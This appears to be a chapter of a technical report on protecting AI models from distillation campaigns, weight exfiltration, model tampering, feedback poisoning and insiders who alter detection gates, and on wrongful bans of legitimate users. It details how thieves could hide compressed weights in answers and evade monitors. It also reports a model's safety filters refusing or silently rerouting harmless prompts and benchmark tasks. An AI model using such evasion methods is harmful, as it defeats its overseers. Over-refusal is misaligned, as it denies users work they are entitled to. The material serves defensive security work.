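Hiding the reasoning traces also makes attempts to collect them easier to detect. Anyone who wants the traces has to ask for something that customers are not supposed to receive, so a classifier can often recognise the attempt from a single request, without examining a window of 1,500 queries or evidence about other accounts. Collecting ordinary answers is harder to detect because the queries can be the same as those a nurse or a programmer would send.

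Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) reports progress with several defences of this kind. One is a two-stage classifier, a design Anthropic also uses against weapons-related content. KultureGeek's *Anthropic dit avoir réduit de 90 à 99 % les attaques* reports that the classifier covers Claude Sonnet 5.5, Opus 5 and 5.5, and Fable 5 and 5.1, and that Anthropic plans to add it to any future model powerful enough to attract distillers. Anthropic had its own staff and outside testers attack the classifier, and fixed the weaknesses they found.

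OpenAI runs classifiers on requests, answers, and the data a model sends to outside tools, since that data could otherwise carry reasoning out unnoticed. It also trains the model to refuse to reveal its reasoning while still explaining its answers. For example, a student who asks why an answer is correct should get a useful explanation without the original reasoning trace.

Both companies combine these checks with action against groups of accounts. Once OpenAI confirms a violation, it acts against the whole network, and in 2026 it acted against thousands to tens of thousands of accounts a week. Anthropic has banned tens of thousands of accounts, often less than two hours after a campaign began, according to Radar Digital's *Anthropic reduces extraction of Claude's reasoning by up to 100 times* (2026). Moonshot's relay sent about 1,250 requests an hour, so a ban after two hours would have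 left it with about 2,500 answers instead of almost 300,000, but a network that sent all its requests in the first hour would lose much less.

Since September 24, Anthropic has also charged for some requests that it blocks before Claude responds. This mostly affects people who keep trying after being blocked. Suppose the classifier blocks 99% of extraction attempts and every charged request costs the same. An extractor then pays for an average of 100 requests per success, instead of the one they would pay for if blocked requests were free. An honest customer with 0.1% of requests wrongly blocked pays only about 0.1% more per answer, but may still object to paying for the provider's mistakes.

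Restricting access to reasoning does little against an extractor who wants only final answers. Jiang's copy could learn programming without the reasoning, and programming was among the main targets of the February campaigns. To protect such skills, providers still depend mostly on linking accounts.

### What the reported figures count

Anthropic and OpenAI both report large improvements, but they measured different things:

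| Figure | What it counts | How the company obtained it |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: 90% to 99% fall | Reasoning tokens that distillers extracted from Claude | Estimate from its own platform |
| Anthropic: false positive rate below 0.1% | Legitimate use that the classifiers wrongly flag | Its own measurement |
| OpenAI: 54.0% to 0.2% | Average success of attacks on reasoning from an earlier request | Internal test |
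| OpenAI: 22.9% to 0.9% | Average success of attacks on reasoning from the current request | Internal test |

The Straits Times' *New safeguards sharply reduce AI distillation attacks* quotes Anthropic as saying that the number of extracted reasoning tokens is "10 to 100 times lower than it was before". Tokens are the word fragments that a language model reads and writes. An operator who used to collect a billion tokens would now get 10 million to 100 million, and the upper end is still a substantial set of training data.

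Anthropic can count only the extraction it recognises, so its measurements can overstate a fall in extraction. Suppose distillers used to take 100 units of reasoning, all of which Anthropic noticed, and now take 25, of which it notices 5. Anthropic would measure a 95% fall when the real fall was 75%. There's no evidence that this has happened, but new defences do push attackers towards methods that the provider has not seen before.

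The figure also excludes final answers and anything distillers take from other providers. KultureGeek notes that a fall on Claude doesn't mean the attackers have given up or that they aren't using another company's models. Anthropic acknowledges that it has not yet faced a highly sophisticated and persistent attempt against the full set of defences. Radar Digital adds that Anthropic does not know how long the results will last.

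The false positive rate probably counts individual requests, because the classifiers evaluate individual requests. At a rate of 0.1%, a service with ten million legitimate queries a day would wrongly block 10,000 of them. The rate does not include legitimate accounts that Anthropic closes by mistake or legitimate programs that fail the check on edited conversations. A provider that links accounts needs a separate false positive rate for bans, since losing an account harms a user far more than losing one answer.

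OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes an adaptive evaluation in which six different models acted as automated attackers and adjusted their attempts to the system's responses. This tests adaptation better than a fixed list of attacks, but human operators may find something that the six models did not. The average success rate fell from 54.0% for GPT-6 Astra under its original safeguards to 0.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra under the new ones. Out of 16,000 attempts, about 8,600 would succeed at the old rate and 32 at the new one. Because both the model and the safeguards changed, the figures do not separate their effects.

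Protecting reasoning is worthwhile only if extractors learn much less without it. OpenAI tested this by training two versions of the same student model on a stronger model's work in programming and defensive cybersecurity. One version was trained on the exact reasoning traces, and the other on what customers normally see, including summaries of the reasoning. The version trained on the traces usually did better after the first round of training. After further training, it did better only when it could use the largest amount of computation tested, and did worse when it had less.

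OpenAI concludes that protecting reasoning traces may limit the transfer of cyberattack skills. The results support a fairly modest version of that claim, because an extractor with enough computing power can partly make up for missing reasoning through additional training. The same was true of the altered answers that Javaheri and colleagues tested.

### The US government's advisory

The US government became more closely involved in 2026. CNAS (2026), a Washington think tank, cites a White House memorandum of April 23 that described deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns by foreign entities, mainly in China. In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI published a joint advisory, *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns* (2026). The agencies accused DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens through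 millions of requests since at least late 2024, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge.

The agencies describe a grey market of proxies known as "transfer stations", which get around regional restrictions and make requests hard to trace. Intermediaries that give customers access to many models can also remove or obscure information about the user. Some companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk and shared them among teams of developers, which is cheaper than paying for each query.

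The agencies first recommend looking for anomalous prompts, accounts, networks and behaviour. They name three signals in particular:

- heavy use relative to the price or type of the subscription
- new accounts that reach their maximum usage immediately
- traffic on the scale of a large company

A personal subscription shared by ten developers would probably stand out on the first of these, because it would be busy nearly all day. A legitimate company that moves its product from another provider could trigger the second on its first day. None of the three would work well against accounts like those in OpenAI's July campaign, which averaged four requests each in two days. The provider would need to link such accounts before measuring their combined usage.

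The second recommendation is to subtly alter the answers given to suspected distillers, to make the data less valuable. But the agencies also report that the companies check the quality of the data they collect to detect countermeasures, and automatically switch to another route when a provider blocks them. Extractors may therefore notice and discard altered answers, while an honest customer who is wrongly suspected has no reason to check. OpenAI's and Anthropic's restrictions on traces avoid this problem because they don't change the answers.

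The third recommendation is to share information, because each provider sees only its own traffic. If an operator splits 30,000 queries equally among three providers, each receives only 10,000 and may not notice anything unusual. Shared payment or network details could help the providers link the three sets of queries. Anthropic and OpenAI both share technical indicators with other AI companies, and Anthropic also shares them with cloud providers. But sharing can also spread mistakes, and a customer whom one provider wrongly links to a proxy network could lose access to several services. Recipients should therefore investigate an indicator before banning a customer because of it.

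The agencies' strongest claim is that distillation is the core of these companies' AI development rather than just a supplement to it. They argue that DeepSeek's published training cost of $5.6 million is misleading because it leaves out the cost of data taken from other models. Their evidence, mostly lists of models and skills, shows what they believe the companies copied but not how much the copying improved the resulting systems.

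At least one of those lists also contains a mistake. The agencies say DeepSeek distilled Claude Sonnet 4.5, among other models, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. Anthropic released Sonnet 4.5 in late September 2025, eight months after DeepSeek released R1. DeepSeek could have used it for a later version of V3, but then the stated period is wrong.

### The dispute over distillation

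The agencies emphasised that distillation is a legitimate way to develop AI, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks*, and nobody in the dispute objects to the technique itself. The agencies object to distilling models without permission, using false accounts and evading regional restrictions, so a model trained on another's outputs is not necessarily stolen.

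The named companies have said little publicly about the detailed accusations. In July, Moonshot denied creating its Kimi K3 model by distillation, according to Tom's Hardware. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, thought it was too soon to judge whether Moonshot had copied from OpenAI. The US agencies later said that Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train K3. The published evidence is not detailed enough to show which account is correct. Z.AI did not immediately respond when Reuters asked about Anthropic's claim that Z.AI had tried to distil Claude while developing its GLM-5.3 model.

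Researchers outside the companies mostly accept that extraction happens but dispute the strongest claims about its importance. In written testimony to the US Senate Judiciary Committee, Toner (2026) finds strong evidence that Chinese companies use distillation to extract capabilities from American models, but calls it far from the only factor in China's progress. In *Responding to AI Distillation Without Panic*, Sokhansanj (2026) urges policymakers to ask how much distillation contributes to the threat before they add new restrictions on AI models.

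The total number of exchanges isn't enough to determine how much the extracted data helped. Thirteen million exchanges could supply most of what a company needs for one skill but very little of what it needs for another. A convincing test would be to train the same model with and without the extracted data and compare the results, as OpenAI did on a small scale with reasoning traces. Only the accused companies have the data and models to run this test for their own products, and they have little reason to publish the results.

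The companies that accuse others of copying their models also supply most of the evidence, measure the success of their own defences and benefit when rivals fall behind. Anthropic, for example, supports US restrictions on selling advanced chips to China and uses the February campaigns as an argument for them. It reasons that Chinese companies' progress depends partly on copying, so their success does not prove that the restrictions have failed. It also argues that copied models can lose the safeguards that prevent misuse, which could be true whatever its commercial motives.

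Critics also accuse these firms of a double standard, because they trained their models on enormous collections of text, often without the writers' consent, and now object when others train on their models' outputs. KultureGeek points to Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement over pirated books and argues that the legal line between permitted learning and appropriation is still unstable. The criticism weakens the companies' moral claim to their models' outputs, especially where those outputs draw on other people's work. It is a weaker objection to their complaint about fraudulent accounts, since a company can enforce its terms of service even if it once treated authors badly.

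## Protecting the weights, the learning path and the gate itself

The query detectors can't stop an intruder who copies the weights from a server. Several other attacks also bypass these detectors or do their damage later, and defending against them requires different components.

| Attack | Route | Components that can stop it |
|---|---|---|
| Sending the weights out over the network | The outbound connection of the servers that hold them | Limits on outbound data, checks on answers |
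| Reading the weights from memory or from the machine | Administrator or physical access | Encryption, trusted hardware |
| Altering or replacing the model | Model files and updates | Signatures, checks at loading, approval of updates |
| Teaching the model wrong behaviour | User feedback that enters the training data | Screening before retraining |
| Switching off detection | The gate's own settings and logs | Approval by two people, tamper-evident records |

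### Limits on outbound data

The weights of a large model can occupy a terabyte, far more than passwords and most other things that intruders steal, so the owner has time to react if the connection is slow. In May 2025, Anthropic introduced preliminary limits on the data leaving the systems that hold its weights. Unusual traffic can trigger a block, and the company hopes eventually to set the limits so low that even an intruder deep inside its systems would probably be caught before copying all the weights.

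Such limits work best when the servers have a narrow interface. For example, they might accept questions from one proxy and return text to it, with no connection to email, file sharing or the open internet. Legitimate bulk transfers, such as moving a new model to another data centre, then need a separate route, perhaps encrypted drives. Anthropic also requires two people to authorise access to the weights. RAND recommends restricting the model's own access to internal services, which matters more as models use software tools.

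Suppose the weights take up one terabyte, or 1,000 gigabytes, and the servers are allowed to send out 10 gigabytes a day. Stealing the weights then takes 100 days. *Aggressive Compression Enables LLM Weight Theft* (Brown, Rivera and colleagues, 2026) assumes the defender has a fixed probability p of noticing the thief each day, so a theft lasting T days goes undetected with probability (1 − p)^T. If p is 1%, a 100-day theft succeeds 37% of the time.

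A large provider can't set the limit that low. A service that produces a trillion tokens a day, at about 4 bytes each, sends customers 4 terabytes of text. A cap on total output has to allow at least that much, which is enough for a thief to take the whole model in six hours. The provider would quickly notice a thief who used the full allowance, because customers would stop receiving answers. But a thief who used only 5% of it could still take 200 gigabytes a day and have the whole model in five days.

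Limits on each server are tighter. If 10,000 servers share the work equally, each sends 400 megabytes a day, and the provider could cap each one at 500. A thief would then need 2,000 days to steal the weights through one server, or about five hours through all 10,000. Servers in one service usually run the same software, so a single flaw might expose many of them. The provider should therefore also watch for small increases across many servers at once.

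Thieves can also shrink the weights before sending them. Brown and colleagues estimate that thieves could compress the weights 16 to 100 times with little loss if they train the model a little more afterwards.

| Outbound data available to the thief | Full terabyte | 16 times smaller | 100 times smaller |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 gigabytes a day | 100 days | 6 days | 1 day |
| One server, 500 megabytes a day | 5.5 years | 125 days | 20 days |
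| Whole service, 4 terabytes a day | 6 hours | 23 minutes | 4 minutes |

With the same 1% daily chance of detection, a six-day theft succeeds 94% of the time. The upper end of the compression range is less certain. Brown and colleagues tested 16-fold compression on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, which lost 1.6% of its accuracy on a general-knowledge test. The larger figures rely partly on how closely compressed weights matched the originals in bigger models. Providers also often store weights in a reduced format, so further compression would shrink them less. Still, an owner who plans around the 100-day figure is probably too optimistic. Brown and colleagues also recommend a forensic watermark, a hidden mark in the weights that helps the owner prove where a stolen copy came from. It is cheap but only useful after the theft.

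A provider can lower the cap by sending less text. Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues (2026), in *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits*, shortened and compressed answers to about 3% of their original size. That would reduce a cap of 4 terabytes a day to 120 gigabytes, and a thief who used the entire daily limit would need about eight days to take one terabyte of weights.

They also tried a much stricter arrangement, in which a small model writes the answer and a stronger one only answers ten yes-or-no questions about it. At 500 tokens per answer, a trillion tokens a day is two billion answers, so ten bits for each would total only 2.5 gigabytes a day. With this help, the small model solved 23% of the school mathematics problems that it had failed but the stronger model could solve. It solved 19% when it answered its own questions, so most of the gain came from reconsidering its answers. The arrangement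 is too weak to replace full answers from the stronger model.

### Checking answers for hidden data

A volume limit doesn't reveal whether a compromised server is hiding pieces of the weights inside ordinary-looking answers. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, propose checking the answers against a trusted copy of the model. A language model usually picks each token partly at random, but a number called the seed determines the random choices. With the same question, weights and seed, a second server should pick the same tokens. The check has four steps:

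1. The API server logs each question, answer and seed.
2. A separate verification server selects logged answers at random, so that an attacker can't predict which ones it will check.
3. It runs the trusted model once over the question and answer together to find which token the model should have picked at each position. This is several times faster than writing the answer again.
4. It scores each mismatch by how likely it is to be innocent, and the security team investigates those that are hard to explain.

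Honest servers also produce mismatches. Computers round numbers as they add them, so adding them in a different order changes the result slightly and can change which token is selected when two score almost equally. In the experiments, this left about 2% of tokens undetermined.

These undetermined tokens limit how much data an attacker can hide. If the check would accept any of k tokens at some position, that position can carry at most log₂ k bits. With two acceptable tokens at 2% of positions and one everywhere else, the limit averages 0.02 × log₂ 2 = 0.02 bits per token, or 2.5 gigabytes over a trillion tokens.

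This simple model assumes that the attacker can't search for answers with unusually many undetermined tokens. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues also measured a more cautious limit. For a model with 30 billion parameters, an attacker trying to avoid detection could use less than 0.5% of the traffic. They estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model from a service that sends about a terabyte a day would then take over 200 days instead of one. For the service that sends 4 terabytes a day, 0.5% is 20 gigabytes, so the theft would take 50 days, or half a day if the attacker could compress the weights by a factor of 100.

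The provider doesn't have to check every answer. If 1% of answers contain hidden data, a random sample of 460 has a 99% chance of including at least one of them. Recognising the hidden data is harder. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues give the false positive rate as below 1% in their summary but as 0.01% in the main text. If these rates apply to single tokens, about 99% of honest 500-token answers would contain a false alarm at 1%, compared with about 5% at 0.01%.

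They leave open how an operator should combine the scores of many tokens. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested a rule that raises an alarm if even one token falls in the most suspicious category. The rule flagged at least 98% of honest streams of 250 answers, but none of the streams from an attacker who didn't know the seed.

Their own detector gathers evidence across whole answers. It uses honest answers to estimate an upper limit q on how often an answer contains a mismatch of a certain size. The evidence starts at 1, and after each new answer the detector multiplies it by

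1 + λ(A − q)

Here A is 1 if the answer contains such a mismatch and 0 if it doesn't, and λ controls how strongly each answer counts. With q = 0.1 and λ = 2, an answer with a mismatch multiplies the evidence by 2.8, and an answer without one multiplies it by 0.8. If four of every ten answers contain a mismatch, the evidence reaches about 16 after ten answers and 260 after twenty. If one in ten does, the evidence falls to 0.38 after ten answers.

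The real detector runs seven such calculations for mismatches of different sizes and raises an alarm when their average reaches 200. This keeps the chance of any false alarm on an honest stream below 1%, however long monitoring continues. The guarantee holds only while the questions, model and software resemble those used for calibration, so a provider has to recalibrate after major changes.

When the attacker did not have the seed, the detector flagged every stream on all four models tested, after a median of 6 to 14 answers, with no false alarms. The streams reused a limited set of recorded answers, so this is weaker evidence than 1,000 independent streams per model would be.

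An attacker who knew the seed was harder to catch. On Qwen3-32B, the detector caught all streams that leaked 0.026 bits per token, after a median of 85 answers. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, it caught none within 250 answers, even at 0.030 bits per token. Large mismatches are more common in that model's honest answers, so leaks stand out less.

At 0.030 bits per token, the whole trillion-token service would leak 3.75 gigabytes a day, so a full terabyte would take nearly nine months. A small secret such as a 256-bit encryption key is much less safe, because it would leak in only about 8,500 tokens, or 17 answers of 500 tokens. Servers that generate answers therefore shouldn't store keys to other systems.

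### Trusted hardware and the secure weight module

Encryption protects weights in storage and on the network, but an ordinary server has to decrypt them to use them. A trusted execution environment, a protected area inside a processor, keeps the weights encrypted in memory and hides them from the rest of the machine. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) describes such hardware as one way to protect weights even from administrators of the cloud where a model runs.

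The hardware also provides attestation, which is evidence of what software it is running. In a typical design, the processor computes a hash of the software at startup and signs it with a key built into the chip. A separate key server compares the hash with a list of approved versions and releases the key that decrypts the weights only if it finds a match. An intruder who installs altered software gets only encrypted files. However, attestation can't show that approved software is free of flaws.

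Gekker and colleagues argue that existing environments depend on dozens of components, and that a flaw in any of them can expose the weights. They propose a secure weight module, a sealed device that would store the weights and do all the model's calculations inside.

| | Trusted execution environment | Secure weight module |
|---|---|---|
| Hardware | A protected area of a general-purpose processor | A separate device built only to run models |
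| Software that could expose the weights | Potentially dozens of components | No operating system or drivers, only a few commands fixed in the hardware |
| Strength against top state attackers | Not designed for sustained attacks by them | Intended to resist them, including physical attacks |
| Availability | Major chip makers and cloud providers offer it | Several years from production |

Inside the module, one memory would hold the weights and accept them only once. A second memory would hold questions, answers and intermediate results. Fixed connections between the two would stop weights from reaching the second. An independent monitor would check that the chip performs only permitted operations, and the device could erase its secrets if someone tried to open it.

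This protection is meant for Security Level 5, which *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) defines as security that could plausibly stop top-priority operations by the world's most capable cyber institutions. The module would be difficult to build because it would need something close to a full AI processor, while existing hardware security modules, which protect encryption keys, contain fairly simple chips. Gekker and colleagues suggest keeping the loss of speed below 10%, and cite estimates of 18 months to four years just to develop tamper resistance against states.

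Even a perfect hardware module would have to return answers, and an extractor could train a surrogate model on them. Gekker and colleagues call this an open problem, so a provider with such a module would still need a query gate.

### Signed models and approved updates

An attacker who can change the model's files may not need to steal them. A few altered weights could make a fraud detector approve certain payments without creating any unusual traffic for the query detectors to flag.

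Signatures let the operator detect such changes. The Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF, 2025) published a standard format for them. The model's developer computes a hash of every file, lists the hashes in a manifest, and signs the manifest with a private key. Before loading the model, the operator's software computes the hashes again and checks the signature. If an attacker changes one weight, the hash of the file containing it no longer matches the manifest. If the attacker also replaces the hash in the manifest, the signature check fails.

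NVIDIA signs every version of the models it hosts in its NGC catalogue this way. IBM also offers signatures, though it still calls the feature experimental, and tells users to check that the signature carries IBM's identity. This check matters because anyone can sign a file with their own key. Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* recommends signing models automatically during training with a short-lived certificate, which leaves less time to misuse the certificate if it is stolen.

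A Google engineer quoted by OpenSSF advises verifying the model's signature every time the model is used, because someone could alter the files after the download. Verification requires hashing the files, which takes about eight minutes for a one-terabyte model at 2 gigabytes a second, but the server only has to do it when it loads the model.

If someone corrupted the training data, the developer will sign the corrupted model, so a valid signature doesn't show that a model is good. An attacker might also load an old version that still has a valid signature but weaker safeguards, so the loading software also needs a current list of approved versions. RAND recommends documenting and reviewing all changes to training data, model code and configurations. One engineer could propose an update and another approve it after comparing its test results with those of the current version. Inference verification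 adds a check after loading, because altered weights would eventually produce tokens that the trusted copy would not.

### Screening feedback before retraining

User feedback can change a model without anyone touching its files. This happened when near-identical samples of one ransomware family misled the VirusTotal service. Suppose a retraining set contains 1,000 varied, genuine samples of a family and 9,000 near-identical ones from an attacker. If every file counts equally, 90% of what the model learns about the family comes from the attacker. The operator can instead group near-copies, as the detectors for probing attacks do, and keep one file from each group. If the genuine samples form 800 groups and the attacker's form 20, the attacker's share falls to 2.4%. Because a real outbreak also produces many near-copies, grouping loses information about how common the family is, but it keeps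 examples of it.

An attacker with more varied samples could get past this check, so the operator should also test the retrained model on trusted examples that users can't influence. The operator should report the results separately for each family. If one family makes up 1% of the test, a model that gets all of it wrong loses at most one percentage point of overall accuracy, which a reviewer might dismiss.

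Developers also need to limit how much human feedback one group of accounts can contribute, or thousands of linked accounts could outvote everyone else. Waiting before using the feedback gives reviewers time to find such groups. A chatbot that learns continuously leaves almost no time for review. For example, users changed the behaviour of the chatbot Tay in less than a day.

### Who can change the gate

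Someone with an administrator's password can defeat a detector without having to evade it. If they raise its alarm threshold far enough, it keeps running but reports no attacks, just as it would if there were none. They could also exempt one account, turn off logging, or add attack queries to the detector's reference traffic.

Changes to thresholds, exemptions and reference data should need approval from two people, as access to Anthropic's model weights does. The record of each change should include the old and new values, the reason, and both approvers' names. The staff who tune the detectors shouldn't be able to delete these records. In an emergency, such as a faulty detector blocking thousands of customers at night, one engineer alone could loosen a threshold for an hour, after which the old value would return automatically.

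The operator can also replay recorded attack traffic through the gate every day. If a detector that normally flags all of it suddenly flags none, someone has changed a setting or broken something.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues suggest protecting the logs with a Merkle tree. The logging system hashes every record, joins the hashes in pairs, hashes each pair, and repeats until one hash remains. Changing any record changes that final hash. Several independent systems keep copies of hashes they have seen, so an attacker who rewrites the log would have to alter all of those copies too. Anyone with the final hash can confirm that a particular record is in a log of a million records using only about 20 other hashes.

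The tree can't correct a record that was false when the system wrote it, so the logging component should run separately from the servers it monitors. Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues give similar advice for the verification server, which could have its own engineers and send out only its decisions. A gate's detectors could be isolated in the same way, since the gate needs only a score from them.

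The query store is a valuable target because it holds customers' private data and, if it keeps answers with the questions, a ready-made training set for a surrogate. A service with ten million queries a day collects 300 million question-answer pairs in 30 days, almost 19 times the 16 million exchanges in the campaigns that Anthropic reported in February. A thief could take these pairs without sending any queries, and they might include reasoning traces that customers never see.

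Limits on outbound data protect the detector's store less well than they protect the weights. At 500 tokens per answer, 16 million answers take up about 32 gigabytes before compression, which an attacker could copy out in just over three days at 10 gigabytes a day. The operator should therefore keep answers out of the store, since most detectors need only embeddings or hashes of the questions. Blacklight's one-way hashes are a good choice where they work. Embeddings still contain much of a question's meaning, so the operator should encrypt them and delete them after a short time.

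The store should also be separate from the detector's thresholds and secret values. A thief who obtained both could test queries against a private copy of the detector, leaving no record in the real one.

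## What the gate costs legitimate users

Because a gate inspects every customer's queries and almost all customers are honest, even an accurate detector can flag more honest accounts than attacking ones.

### Rare attacks and false alarms

Suppose a service has 1,000,000 accounts, 1,000 of which are extracting the model. The table applies the rates that Liu and colleagues measured for MMD and the re-fitted PRADA.

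| Detector | True positive rate | False positive rate | Extractors flagged | Honest accounts flagged | Extractors among flagged accounts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMD | 100% | 0.3% | 1,000 | 2,997 | 25% |
| PRADA | 77.8% | 7.3% | 778 | 72,927 | 1% |

MMD flags every extractor here, but three out of four accounts it flags are honest. The 0.3% false positive rate applies to mixed traffic windows, and the rate for single accounts is probably higher, which would make the share of flagged accounts that are honest higher too.

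The odds that a flagged account is an extractor are the odds before the alarm multiplied by the true positive rate and divided by the false positive rate. Before the alarm, the odds are 1 to 999. An MMD alarm raises them to about 1 to 3, and a PRADA alarm to about 1 to 94. If 10,000 of the accounts were extracting, an MMD alarm would raise the odds to more than 3 to 1. An alarm from the same detector is therefore more likely to be correct in groups where extraction is common, such as new accounts.

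The unit of the false positive rate matters even more at this scale. If a service handles a billion legitimate requests, a rate of 0.1% per request wrongly blocks a million of them, while a rate of 0.1% per account affects 999 of the 999,000 honest customers. Per-request errors disrupt automated work the most. If a program needs 200 requests to finish a task and errors are independent, a 0.1% rate gives it an 18% chance of at least one wrongful block.

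Errors often fall repeatedly on the same people, and a low average error rate does little to help those customers. The Register's *It blocked us at 'hello' Anthropic Fable 5 refusing innocuous prompts* describes the case of Mike Famulare, a scientist at the Institute for Disease Modeling. A safety filter on Claude Fable 5 switched essentially all of his sessions to an older model at the first message, even for inputs like "Hello".

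### Choosing when to act

The earlier rule for choosing a response is easier to apply to alarms in terms of odds. If p is the probability that an account is an extractor, H is the cost of a false alarm and M is the cost of a miss, meaning the damage that a response would have prevented, the gate should act when

p/(1 − p) > H/M

The left side is the odds of an attack. The table below applies the rule to hypothetical costs, using the same figures for a slowdown and a ban as before.

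| Response | Cost of a false alarm | Cost of a miss | Odds needed | After an MMD alarm (odds 0.33) | After a PRADA alarm (odds 0.011) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | $1 | $50 | 0.02 | Warn | Do nothing |
| Slowdown | $10 | $100 | 0.1 | Slow down | Do nothing |
| Ban | $5,000 | $1,000 | 5 | Do not ban | Do not ban |

An alarm alone would justify a ban only if the detector flagged at most about 200 honest accounts alongside the 1,000 extractors, a false positive rate of 0.02%. The operator could also look for more evidence. Suppose 40% of the flagged extractors share a payment card with another flagged account, but only 2% of the flagged honest customers do. Banning only accounts with a shared card would remove 400 extractors and 60 honest customers. That is about 6.7 extractors for each honest customer, high enough odds for a ban, but 600 extractors would keep their accounts.

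Liu and colleagues tested lowering MMD's threshold on five of their pairs of query sets. With the threshold at the 95th percentile of benign scores, the detector caught 74.4% of windows with 5% attack queries and raised no false alarms. At the 90th percentile, it caught 83.6% of them and flagged 1.6% of benign windows.

On a service with 6,700 windows a day, ten of which contain an extractor at that share, the looser threshold would catch about one more extractor a day and raise 107 more false alarms. By the same rule, the change is worthwhile only if a miss does more than about 116 times as much harm as a false alarm. At 20 minutes each, the extra alarms would also take 36 hours of staff time a day.

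The measured rate of 0.0% for the stricter threshold is uncertain because the sample is small. A single run of the main test has 50 benign windows for each of the five pairs, or 250 in total. At that sample size, a rate of 1.6% is only four flagged windows, and a detector with a true rate of 1% could easily flag none.

### Who looks like an extractor

Like extractors, people who evaluate models send thousands of varied questions, record every answer and rarely ask a follow-up. Many also use one model to grade another's work. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns that extractors ask a grading model to explain its complete method so they can copy its reasoning. A researcher who wants to know whether a grade is fair might ask for the same explanation.

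Safeguards have already interfered with evaluations. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Claude Fable 5 refused about 35% of the tasks in Agents' Last Exam, a test of long, complex tasks. It flagged science questions as cybersecurity or biology and switched to Claude Opus 4.8 partway through. The switch appeared in a separate log entry, not in the response, so an evaluator could have credited one model with another's work. These filters target dangerous knowledge rather than extraction, but an extraction detector could distort a test in the same way.

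Security professionals run into such filters because defenders and attackers study the same weaknesses. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* lists penetration testing, vulnerability research and malware analysis among the legitimate activities that use the same knowledge as attacks. When its monitors flagged such work on GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI sent the requests to the less capable GPT-5.2. The filters can affect other fields too. Osmani, a software developer, lists harmless queries that Fable 5 passed to a weaker model, including one about a statistics calculator for clinical trials.

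Companies with automated workloads send many similar requests at high speed. A firm that classifies 200,000 invoices overnight, all with the same instructions, would look unusual in volume, timing and prompt structure. Individuals can have this problem too. *Suspended from Antigravity & Gemini Code Assist*, a post by vrbarros on Google's developer forum, reports a suspension after a few hours of using Google's programming tool. The user had no bots but had installed a browser extension that tracked usage limits, and suspected it had triggered the ban. A reply said Google was automatically restoring all affected accounts, which suggests this was not an isolated mistake.

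People on shared networks can lose service because of a stranger's behaviour. Addresses in the older internet format, IPv4, are scarce, so many internet providers put hundreds or thousands of customers behind one address. In *One IP address, many users*, Giotsas and Fayed studied such addresses on the network of Cloudflare, a company that protects websites. On average, automated programs sent 7% of the requests from shared addresses and 13.1% of those from other addresses. Websites nevertheless applied rate limits to the shared addresses three times as often.

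Africa and parts of Asia rely most on shared internet addresses, so the extra limits on these addresses fall mainly on poorer countries. Cloudflare's own bot detector did not have this bias. The limits came from rules that its customers had set, probably because the requests of many people sharing an address add up to a suspicious total. An AI provider that links accounts by internet address could easily repeat the bias.

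Banning a proxy network also cuts off the unrelated customers whose requests it carries, and they may have no account of their own through which to appeal.

### Wrongful bans and how appeals went

In April 2026, Anthropic cut off more than 60 Claude accounts belonging to Belo, an Argentine financial technology company. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic nuked a company's access to Claude* (2026) reports that the company received no details of what it had done wrong and could appeal only through a web form. Its staff lost the conversation histories and connections to other software that they relied on for daily work. Anthropic restored access after 15 hours, and Belo's chief executive said the ban was apparently a false positive. The case had attracted wide attention online by then, so it isn't clear whether the appeal alone would have worked.

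According to the notice quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude shut down firm without explanation*, Anthropic's automated systems had found many signs of policy violations, and its staff had reviewed and validated the findings. Human review therefore did not prevent the mistake. The notice did not specify what the reviewers had examined. A reviewer who sees only the evidence that triggered the alarm may well confirm the detector's result.

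An employee of an agricultural technology company, writing as alpinisme, gives a similar account in *Anthropic bans orgs without warning*. About 70 users lost access with no warning to them or the company's administrators. Each user's email seemed to describe an individual ban, so they realised the whole company had been banned only after comparing notes. At least a day later, they had no reply to their appeal. The developer Peter Steinberger got a suspended account back within hours, again after public attention. A small company without a large online following might wait much longer.

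Anthropic (2026) reports a total of 11.4 million bans in the first half of 2026. The totals for late 2024 come from Anthropic (2025), and those for late 2025 from *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately*.

| Period | Accounts banned | Appeals | Bans overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July–December 2024 | 1.1 million | 36,000 | 1,500 | 4.2% |
| July–December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
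| January–June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

These bans cover all kinds of violations, and Anthropic doesn't say how many were for extraction. Between the last two periods, bans increased about eightfold and successful appeals about 25-fold. Either Anthropic made more mistakes per ban or it became better at correcting them.

These figures are not enough to calculate a false positive rate. If every successful appeal corrected a mistake, Anthropic wrongly banned at least 42,000 accounts in six months. If the 96.5% of banned users who did not appeal were innocent as often as those who did, the total would be about 1.2 million. That is probably far too high, because someone with thousands of fraudulent accounts has little reason to appeal each ban. But some honest users don't appeal either, because they give up or open an account with another provider.

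### Delay, weaker answers and identity checks

A gate can add little to the cost of running a model. For a provider that spends $100 million a year running a model, Anthropic's redesigned weapons filters would add about $1 million, compared with $23.7 million for the first version, and customers would eventually pay part of the added cost. Simple checks are too fast for customers to notice, so delay matters mainly when the gate limits their request rate or makes them repeat a failed request.

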